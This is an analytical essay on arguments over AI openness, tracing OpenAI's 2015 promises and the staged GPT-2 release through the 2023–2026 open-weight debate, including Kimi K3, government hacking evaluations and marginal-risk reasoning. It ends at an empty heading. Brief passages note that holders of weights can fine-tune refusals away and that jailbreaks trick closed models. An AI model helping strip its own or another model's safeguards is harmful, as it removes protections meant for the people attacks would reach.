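# Early arguments about AI openness (2015–2019) and their return in the debate over open model weights

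## The two debates: OpenAI's founding to GPT-2, and open weights since 2023

The debate over openness in artificial intelligence is about how much developers should share with the public: their research papers, code, training data, or finished models. It has had two busy periods. The first ran from December 2015, when researchers and Silicon Valley investors founded OpenAI and promised to share its work, to November 2019, when OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, a text-writing model that it had at first held back. The second, which began in 2023, is about the narrower question of whether anyone should be able to download highly capable models and run them without the developer's involvement. Several people have taken part in both, and many of the arguments sound alike.

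### Weights, and what happens when a developer releases them

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts, while working through vast amounts of text, until the system can predict and generate text. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and they hold most of what the model learned during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough hardware and the code that specifies how the numbers combine.

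The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through a programming interface (an API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that there are positions in between. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release them under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

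People often confuse "open-weight" with "open-source". Source code is the text that programmers write. With the source code of an ordinary program, a competent programmer can read how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Weights don't allow this, because nobody can tell from a trillion numbers what data went into them or why the model behaves as it does. An open-source model should therefore come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process that covers. Many of the models that newspapers call open-source are only open-weight. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious with such models because "we might not know what's in there".

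People who have a model's weights can modify it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples, such as text in a language that the original training data neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and share the altered copy. Closed models are also vulnerable, because users trick them with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") and some developers let customers fine-tune through the API. But the developer of a closed model can still watch how people use it, close an account or repair a fault for everyone at once.

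The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives all of that up. It can delete the files from its own site and ask hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it cannot reach copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Very large models are somewhat easier to control because they tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA noted that legal tools such as takedown requests are more effective there than on private machines.

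### The first debate, 2015–2019

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with a billion dollars in pledges and two co-chairs, the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI (2015) said the company would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether that would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs in many hands were more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single, vastly more powerful AI was.

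The best-known reply, Scott Alexander's long Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), came within a week. It quoted that interview and attacked its premises. Alexander worried that publishing everything would let the most careless developer in the world set the pace, and that this would be disastrous if AI went from below human ability to far above it very quickly (a "hard takeoff").

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. It judged the near-term effects of openness mostly good and the longer-term ones complex. That August, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) took up the idea of treating these kinds of openness separately in *Clopen AI*. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both "really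 bad" and wanted a separate decision for each part of a system. She considered papers and data fairly safe to share, since it is hard to rebuild a system from them, but thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run a human-level AI before anyone had thoroughly tested it.

OpenAI itself became more cautious. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it still committed to publishing most of its research but said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce publication in the future.

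About ten months later, OpenAI acted on that sentence. On 14 February 2019, its *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt fairly coherently for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

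*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Jeremy Howard, 2019) reports that academic researchers in the field mostly reacted badly. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, disagreed that the model was nothing special and took the question of release seriously. He set out to make the case for publishing it because he thought nobody had made that case well, but he concluded, "Frankly, I don't know."

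In 2015 OpenAI said it would share papers, blog posts, code and patents, but didn't mention weights. In 2019 it published a technical paper about GPT-2 without much hesitation, and the dispute was over releasing the trained model. Most of the early arguments are therefore about research and code, and only the last of them are about weights in the sense used in the debate since 2023.

### The second debate, 2023–2025

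The debate over open weights started with a leak. In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced the language model LLaMA and offered the weights, case by case, to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* recounts that on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests, one of which removed a copy from the code-hosting site GitHub, and defended its policy of sharing with researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that the argument between open and closed development had intensified again within days. That July Meta dropped the application process for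 the successor, Llama 2, and let the public download the weights for commercial as well as research use.

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. NTIA (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict the open models then available, but to watch for signs of danger and be ready to act on them. The report also established some of the terms people have used since. It assessed danger as marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. It recommended tracking the capability lag, the time open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed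 ones.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The release drew wide attention to Chinese open-weight models. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Reddit that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* reported that spring that OpenAI had, as a result, promised its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. OpenAI kept its most capable systems closed, as did Google, which also offers a family of open-weight models.

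### July 2026

The two debates came closest to each other during two weeks in the summer of 2026. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, or 17 July, according to Scientific American. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's own service, which ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers after three days. But Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the company's own benchmark results, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. It was also much cheaper to use than comparable models.

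On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them except under licence. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, listed milder options, including procurement rules and public pressure, and observed that an outright ban on something anyone can download would be nearly unenforceable.

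On 23 July, a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with Nvidia chips that US rules barred it from having, and of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). On the same day, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking abilities and placed it significantly below other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In China, the government was apparently considering export restrictions on the country's AI technology, including open-weight models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

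The industry answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Its 25 first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, give customers control over what they build and help defenders against cyberattacks. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern. Accounts differ on who organised the letter. Axios treats it as Huang's, whereas Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it.

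OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading American developers of closed models, were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety as a cover for protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

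On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights, as promised. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described this as the largest open-weight release so far. The same day, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about the people he was worried about. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards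 easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories to the letter. The government had still not decided. On 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who called restrictions on the use of Chinese models a fight "still being negotiated separately" from the administration's new scheme for cooperating with developers before they release a model.

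### The same people, and the same arguments?

Altman committed to openness in 2015, led OpenAI through its closed years, and was still leading it when it joined the 2026 letter. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and released the weights of its model Grok-1 in March 2024. Amodei and Jack Clark both co-wrote the 2019 announcement that OpenAI would hold GPT-2 back. The *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) lists Clark as OpenAI's strategy and communications director in April 2018, and he later founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. The day after Anthropic's statement on open weights appeared, both men's names were on a different open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2, firmly supported openness in 2023,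 when he argued against proposals to license the development of powerful models.

An argument from the first debate has resurfaced in the second if a later author reasons from the same premises to the same conclusion, even without citing or knowing of the earlier author. Familiar names appear in both debates, but that alone doesn't show that a particular argument has returned.

Two arguments can share a conclusion or a premise without being the same argument. The 2026 letter and OpenAI's founders both favoured wide distribution, but one of the letter's reasons is that companies don't want to depend on a single supplier, and the founding announcement contains no similar reason. Krakovna wrote in 2016 that a released human-level system would be hard to shut down or to stop from copying itself. Ten years later the letter's signatories and Amodei both accepted that nobody can take released weights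 back. But Krakovna concluded that developers should keep some of the code to themselves, while the signatories concluded that governments should leave open weights alone, and Amodei concluded that governments should require tests before release.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a plain choice between open and closed, as Krakovna did, and recommends tiers of release. Its tiers depend on how much risk an assessment finds in the model, while hers depended on which component the developer was sharing. The two proposals are related, but I would not count the later one as a return of the earlier one.

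The test applies only to premises that meet two conditions. Authors before 2019 mostly wrote about code and research, so their premises carry over only where the point was that a stranger could run the system, which open weights now allow. The premises must also be specific enough to be wrong. The claim that "openness has risks" appears in every year of both debates, so it doesn't show continuity between them. Alexander's claim that open publication lets the most careless developer set the pace is specific enough for a later author to repeat, amend or abandon.

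## "Someone else will release it anyway"

People who want a developer to release a powerful model often argue that holding it back would achieve little, because somebody else will soon publish an equivalent. This replaceability argument was already part of the dispute over GPT-2, and it depends on four claims:

- Other developers can soon build an equivalent model.
- At least one of them will release it.
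- Their release will do about as much harm as the original would have done.
- Withholding the original costs something, for instance because outside researchers can't study it.

If all four claims are true, a developer that withholds its model gives something up and prevents almost nothing. But each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that two students could train a copy of a model doesn't show that anyone will publish one, or that the copy is any good.

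### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights, over five times as many as the original. Yet nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had chosen to release their models in stages, as OpenAI was doing. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

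Within days of OpenAI's August update, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither student had previous experience with language models. They adapted the published code of Grover, a model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. For training data, they collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three up-votes, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI hadn't published its rules for filtering the pages, so the students made up their own. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

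The copy seems to have been close to the original. The students reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the two models predicted most of the datasets about equally well.

At least one attempt to copy GPT-2 fell well short of the original. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a 1.5-billion-weight model earlier in the year but decided not to publish it. He used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. His *Addendum* reports a comparison that OpenAI helped him make, using tests on which lower scores are better. His model scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on WikiText2, a standard test built from Wikipedia articles, and 109.47 against 8.63 on LAMBADA. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, although he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them.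 OpenAI did not publish how good the other replications it had counted were, and some may have been no better than his.

This part of the argument is stronger than the record of those six months suggests, because a single publisher is enough to make an equivalent model available to everyone. If six groups can build a model and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. In practice the groups don't decide independently. Hugging Face and the Grover team were following OpenAI's example, so OpenAI's restraint made a release by others less likely, at least for a while.

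OpenAI discussed the Munich and Brown copies in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It accepted that "security through obscurity" no longer worked for models like this one, and that what one laboratory achieves by withholding a model depends on what other laboratories do. It still thought staged release had been useful, because the time between releases let OpenAI and its partners analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that others had released larger models since August, and that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

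Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the policy moot. Cohen thought it had slowed countermeasures more than replication. But the policy ran for almost nine months, and OpenGPT-2 was available for only about the last ten weeks. The replaceability argument was wrong for the first six months, since nobody else had released an equivalent. It is much harder to say whether the policy prevented any harm in that time. It may have prevented very little, since OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions.

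### GPT-3 took almost two years

The next model, GPT-3, shows how much the timing can vary. OpenAI described it in May 2020 but did not release its weights. Rethink Priorities' 2022 history, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, reports that DeepMind had a better model within seven months but kept it closed too. Nobody openly released an equally good model until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3, and even then researchers had to apply for the full version.

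Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on the final training run and $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later Meta needed about $6 million in total, because chips had improved and more of the necessary software and know-how was public. Two master's students with donated computing time could no longer build a comparable model. Nearly all the organisations that did so in those two years were companies with more than $10 million behind them, or partnerships that included one.

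Rethink Priorities also estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model on their own equipment once weights became more widely available in 2022. This estimate is relevant to OpenAI's remark about motivated actors, because a company that trains a copy privately gives access only to its own staff, while a company that publishes the weights gives access to everyone who can afford to run the model. DeepMind's model, the best equivalent that existed at the end of 2020, therefore didn't give outsiders who wanted to misuse GPT-3 a substitute for its weights.

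Secrecy about the research seems to have helped as well. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its own paper by about nine. Rethink Priorities judged that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though it didn't estimate by how much. It thought that if OpenAI and others had never published the relevant papers, another group would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen.

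### Marginal risk

The replaceability argument asks people to forecast what rivals will do. In the debate over open weights, researchers developed a version that relies less on forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that it isn't enough to show that someone could do harm with an open-weight model. One has to estimate its marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers. They proposed six steps, which can be followed using their example of criminals who look for flaws in software:

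1. Identify the threat. Criminals might use a model to find flaws automatically and then break into other people's systems.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models. Criminals already have automated tools for finding flaws, and some use closed models.
3. Assess the existing defences. Software companies search their own products for flaws and issue repairs.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add. Criminals would have to find more flaws, or find them faster or more cheaply, than they do already.
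5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves against whatever is new. Companies can run the same models on their own code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Repairs only help, for example, if customers install them.

They judged the marginal risk in this example to be low with the models of the time, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and there were few good defences. They also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. Several studies of biological weapons, for instance, had shown that a model would provide dangerous information but had not checked whether people could find it on the internet.

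Like the replaceability argument, a marginal-risk assessment compares the harm with and without a release, but it relies on observations instead of predictions. Gokaslan and Cohen said that many others could replicate GPT-2. Under the newer framework, a developer would have to point to an equivalent model or tool that people can already get. A model that a rival will probably publish soon wouldn't count until its release.

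NTIA used this approach in its 2024 report partly for fairness, arguing that the government shouldn't restrict open-weight models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to distribute another. It also wanted the government to track the capability lag so that officials could prepare for future developments, but it didn't treat those developments as an excuse for developers.

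Developers have written related ideas into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do before releasing a dangerous model. Meta's framework of February 2025 put a model in its highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its listed catastrophic scenarios, so a model that added nothing to existing tools wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it wasn't meaningfully adding to the overall danger. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic's own contribution would be small. OpenAI's decision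 to release gpt-oss in August 2025 relied partly on a test of whether a deliberately misused version could do much more than existing open models.

These clauses make sense for each company separately, but they depend on one another. If one developer lowers its safeguards because a rival has, a third can cite both. OpenAI's conditions are an attempt to slow this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

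### How far behind open-weight models are

If an equivalent open-weight model doesn't exist yet, the next question is how long one will take to appear. The most detailed measurement is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

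AISI tested models in two ways. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Some suited people with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. For each open model, AISI then looked for a closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

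The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out a little under seven months earlier. AISI put less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill or may be bad at long tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

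The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026). In overall ability, it found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Open-weight models may therefore be catching up faster in hacking than in general. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but that range referred to overall ability.

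All of these figures describe the past. In April 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and in July AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. Moonshot had launched it in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

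| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag | What was compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 (August 2019) | 6 months | Predicting text | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months | General ability | Rethink Priorities |
| Leading models of the time | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | Hacking | AISI |
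| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | General ability | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | Hacking, short tasks | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | 5 months | Hacking, simulated networks | AISI |

The table suggests that the claim "others can build an equivalent soon" was true of GPT-2 and false of GPT-3, and is true again now, if "soon" means about half a year. The table can't show a precise trend because its rows measure different things.

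### Kimi K3 and the choice of baseline

A rival's model may be nearly as capable in general and still much less useful to a criminal. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models get partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the software. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

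On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if told to and given a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

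Whether K3 added any risk depends on what you compare it with. It was far behind the best closed models, but the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which members of the public can't do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal choosing a tool in July 2026 would therefore have been comparing an unguarded K3 with a more capable closed model that might refuse to help and might report him. K3 added some risk compared with the open-weight models he could already download. The best of those was GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24%, and got six steps further into the network. The four public models that had previously completed the attack were all closed.

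The ExploitBench result didn't stay reassuring for long either. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. The score had more than doubled in two months, though Z.ai had only trained GLM-5.2 further rather than building a new model. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai hadn't been aiming for.

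Rivals can also deliberately weaken a model before they release it. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. If that had worked well, the open model would be less useful to attackers than the withheld model it replaced. But a few weeks later AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, so the model still had much of that ability. Casper and colleagues point out that people can also add harmful abilities to an open-weight model by fine-tuning it.

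Cost can both help and hinder attackers who use open models. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about seventy with DeepSeek, and so may not need the stronger model. But someone who wants to avoid the developer's own service needs the hardware to run the model. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take around a hundred high-end Nvidia chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open equivalent would help the best attackers but wouldn't be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He says his figures are rough, and they apply to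 the very largest models.

### What five months are worth

Withholding a model can still help even if someone else will release an equally harmful equivalent. If the equivalent arrives five months later, withholding gives people five months to repair software. AISI likewise describes the capability lag as preparation time for defenders.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose that criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks in the first month if the developer released an unguarded model today, and that defenders fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses every month whether or not the model is public. Attacks would then fall to 90 in the second month and 81 in the third, adding up to about 1,000 in the long run. If the model comes out five months later, defenders have already fixed 41% of the weaknesses, so attacks start at 59 a month and add up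 to about 590. The delay permanently prevents about 410 attacks, even though the model is eventually released.

The share of attacks that withholding prevents depends heavily on the speed of repair and the length of the lag. If defenders fix only 2% of the weaknesses each month, withholding prevents a little under 10% of the attacks with a five-month lag. At the faster rate of repair, it would prevent 65% with a ten-month lag but only 34% with a four-month lag. If the lag keeps falling as it has since 2025, withholding will therefore prevent considerably fewer attacks.

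The best reply to this objection is that defenders may not repair anything while they wait. If companies only act once attackers have the model, a five-month delay postpones all 1,000 attacks and prevents none. Cohen went further in his complaint about GPT-2, arguing that people needed the model to develop countermeasures at all. A closed developer can partly address this by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it let a small group of partners use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Lambert, who defends open weights, called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". But he also asked how much people could clean up in that time and what would never get fixed, and he objected to relying on a single private company to secure the world's infrastructure. The value of delay depends mostly on what share of the dangerous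 flaws defenders repair during the lag, which nobody has yet measured.

The replaceability argument is quite strong when a follower makes it, but much weaker when the leader does. The 4 to 7 months are the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, so they are roughly the delay that Anthropic or OpenAI gains by not publishing the weights of its leading model. A developer whose model is only slightly ahead of other open-weight models gains far less. Moonshot, for example, published K3 on 27 July. By the middle of August Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3, which was better at exploiting flaws, and it planned to release the weights about two weeks after the launch. Assuming that Z.ai would have done the same anyway, Moonshot could have delayed open weights this capable by about a month by withholding K3.

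### Ten small steps

Marginal-risk assessments have a different weakness when there are many of them, because increases in risk that are each small enough to accept can compound into a large one. Suppose that ten developers publish models one after another. Each shows that its model raises the risk of some disaster by only 2% compared with what was already available, and everyone agrees that 2% is too little to justify withholding a useful model. After ten releases, the risk is about 22% higher than at the start (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), and after 35 it would have doubled.

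This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Something similar took place in the summer of 2026, though the scores measure ability, not risk. The best ExploitBench score among open-weight models was 24% in June, 32% in July and 54% for the model that Z.ai launched in August. Moonshot could truthfully have described K3 as a modest step beyond GLM-5.2. Comparing each model with the best closed ones hides the change even more, because those keep improving too. In December AISI found that the gap had "broadly held" since July while the hacking ability of openly available models had gone up. A constant five-month lag therefore doesn't limit how dangerous open-weight models can eventually become.

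One answer is that defences also improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 2% and better security lowers it by 2% before the next, the risk after ten rounds is almost where it began. This is a reasonable hope for software flaws, which people can repair, but a much weaker one for threats where defences improve slowly. Another answer is that when a tenth model can do only what the other nine can, its marginal risk is close to zero, so there is nothing to add up. That is correct, but it does not apply when each model is a bit better than the last, as these were.

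The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues allows a fixed baseline instead of a moving one. An assessor could compare every new model with the situation on a set date, such as January 2026, and limit the total increase in risk since then. But this could be unfair, because the developer whose release crosses the limit may have added no more risk than each of the nine before it. It would also require someone with authority over all ten developers, who are not all in one country.

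### Restraint in one country

Defenders of open weights now most often reply that if one country holds back, others will take its place. Lambert made this argument in Interconnects in April 2026, after the announcement of Mythos had prompted calls for restrictions. He argued that a country that bans open models in general will lose its influence over an important technology, probably for good. If the United States stopped building the best ones, "another country will do this and become the center of the technology". Chinese companies already release most of the strongest open-weight models, which makes his prediction plausible.

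Lambert's argument differs somewhat from Gokaslan and Cohen's. They said that withholding GPT-2 wouldn't keep the model away from people who wanted to misuse it. Lambert says that withholding models has a further downside, because American developers would no longer shape the open models that everyone uses. Both arguments assume that others can build an equivalent and will release it. But Lambert's would still have some force if the foreign model were less dangerous than the American one, since the United States would lose its influence either way.

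This argument is fairly convincing as a case against a general ban, but less so as a reason to publish any particular model. An American developer could release most of its models openly, withhold the one best at hacking for five months, and lose little of the influence that Lambert cares about. Lambert allows that releasing the weights might be "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability, and he wants researchers to work out how to monitor, and if necessary regulate, specific dangerous abilities in open-weight models.

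The reply also treats foreign developers as if nothing could change their behaviour. Hugging Face and the Grover team copied OpenAI's caution in 2019, and two of the leading Chinese developers showed some caution in 2026. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two weeks is a short time. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, they would fix about 5% of them in two weeks.

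## Openness as protection against concentrated power

People who used the replaceability argument claimed that a release would do little harm. OpenAI's founders had a more ambitious reason for sharing AI. They thought it would stop anyone from becoming too powerful.

### What Musk and Altman told Levy

Altman and Musk gave their reasons to Steven Levy in the interview that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex. Musk asked, "do you want many AIs, or a small number of AIs?" He thought many was probably better, especially if each AI acted as an extension of an individual's will. Altman wanted AI to be free to everyone, and contrasted this with a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone would be able to use it, not just Google. He most feared a single dominant AI going wrong, or falling into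 the wrong hands, when nothing else was strong enough to counteract it.

The founders' reasoning seems to be roughly that AI will become far more capable than people, and that if only one person or organisation has such an AI, nobody can stop them from doing what they like with it. On this view, publishing the technology will give many people comparable AIs, so they can keep one another in check. In the interview, neither founder defended the assumption that publication would make people's AIs comparable, though the argument depends on it. A hobbyist who downloads the same program as Google still lacks Google's data centres, so their AIs may not be comparable.

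Apart from the remark about Google, the founders didn't say whose power worried them. A company could dominate the market and then overcharge its customers or decide what they may use AI for. A government could use AI against its own citizens or other countries, or cut people off from it. A small group could use a sudden lead to seize control of a country, or of the world. A free model can restrain a dominant company even if it is a bit worse than the company's own, because customers only need an alternative. Openness would have to achieve much more to stop a group from seizing control, because other people's AIs would have to be strong enough to resist and already running when the attempt came.

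### Alexander's reply

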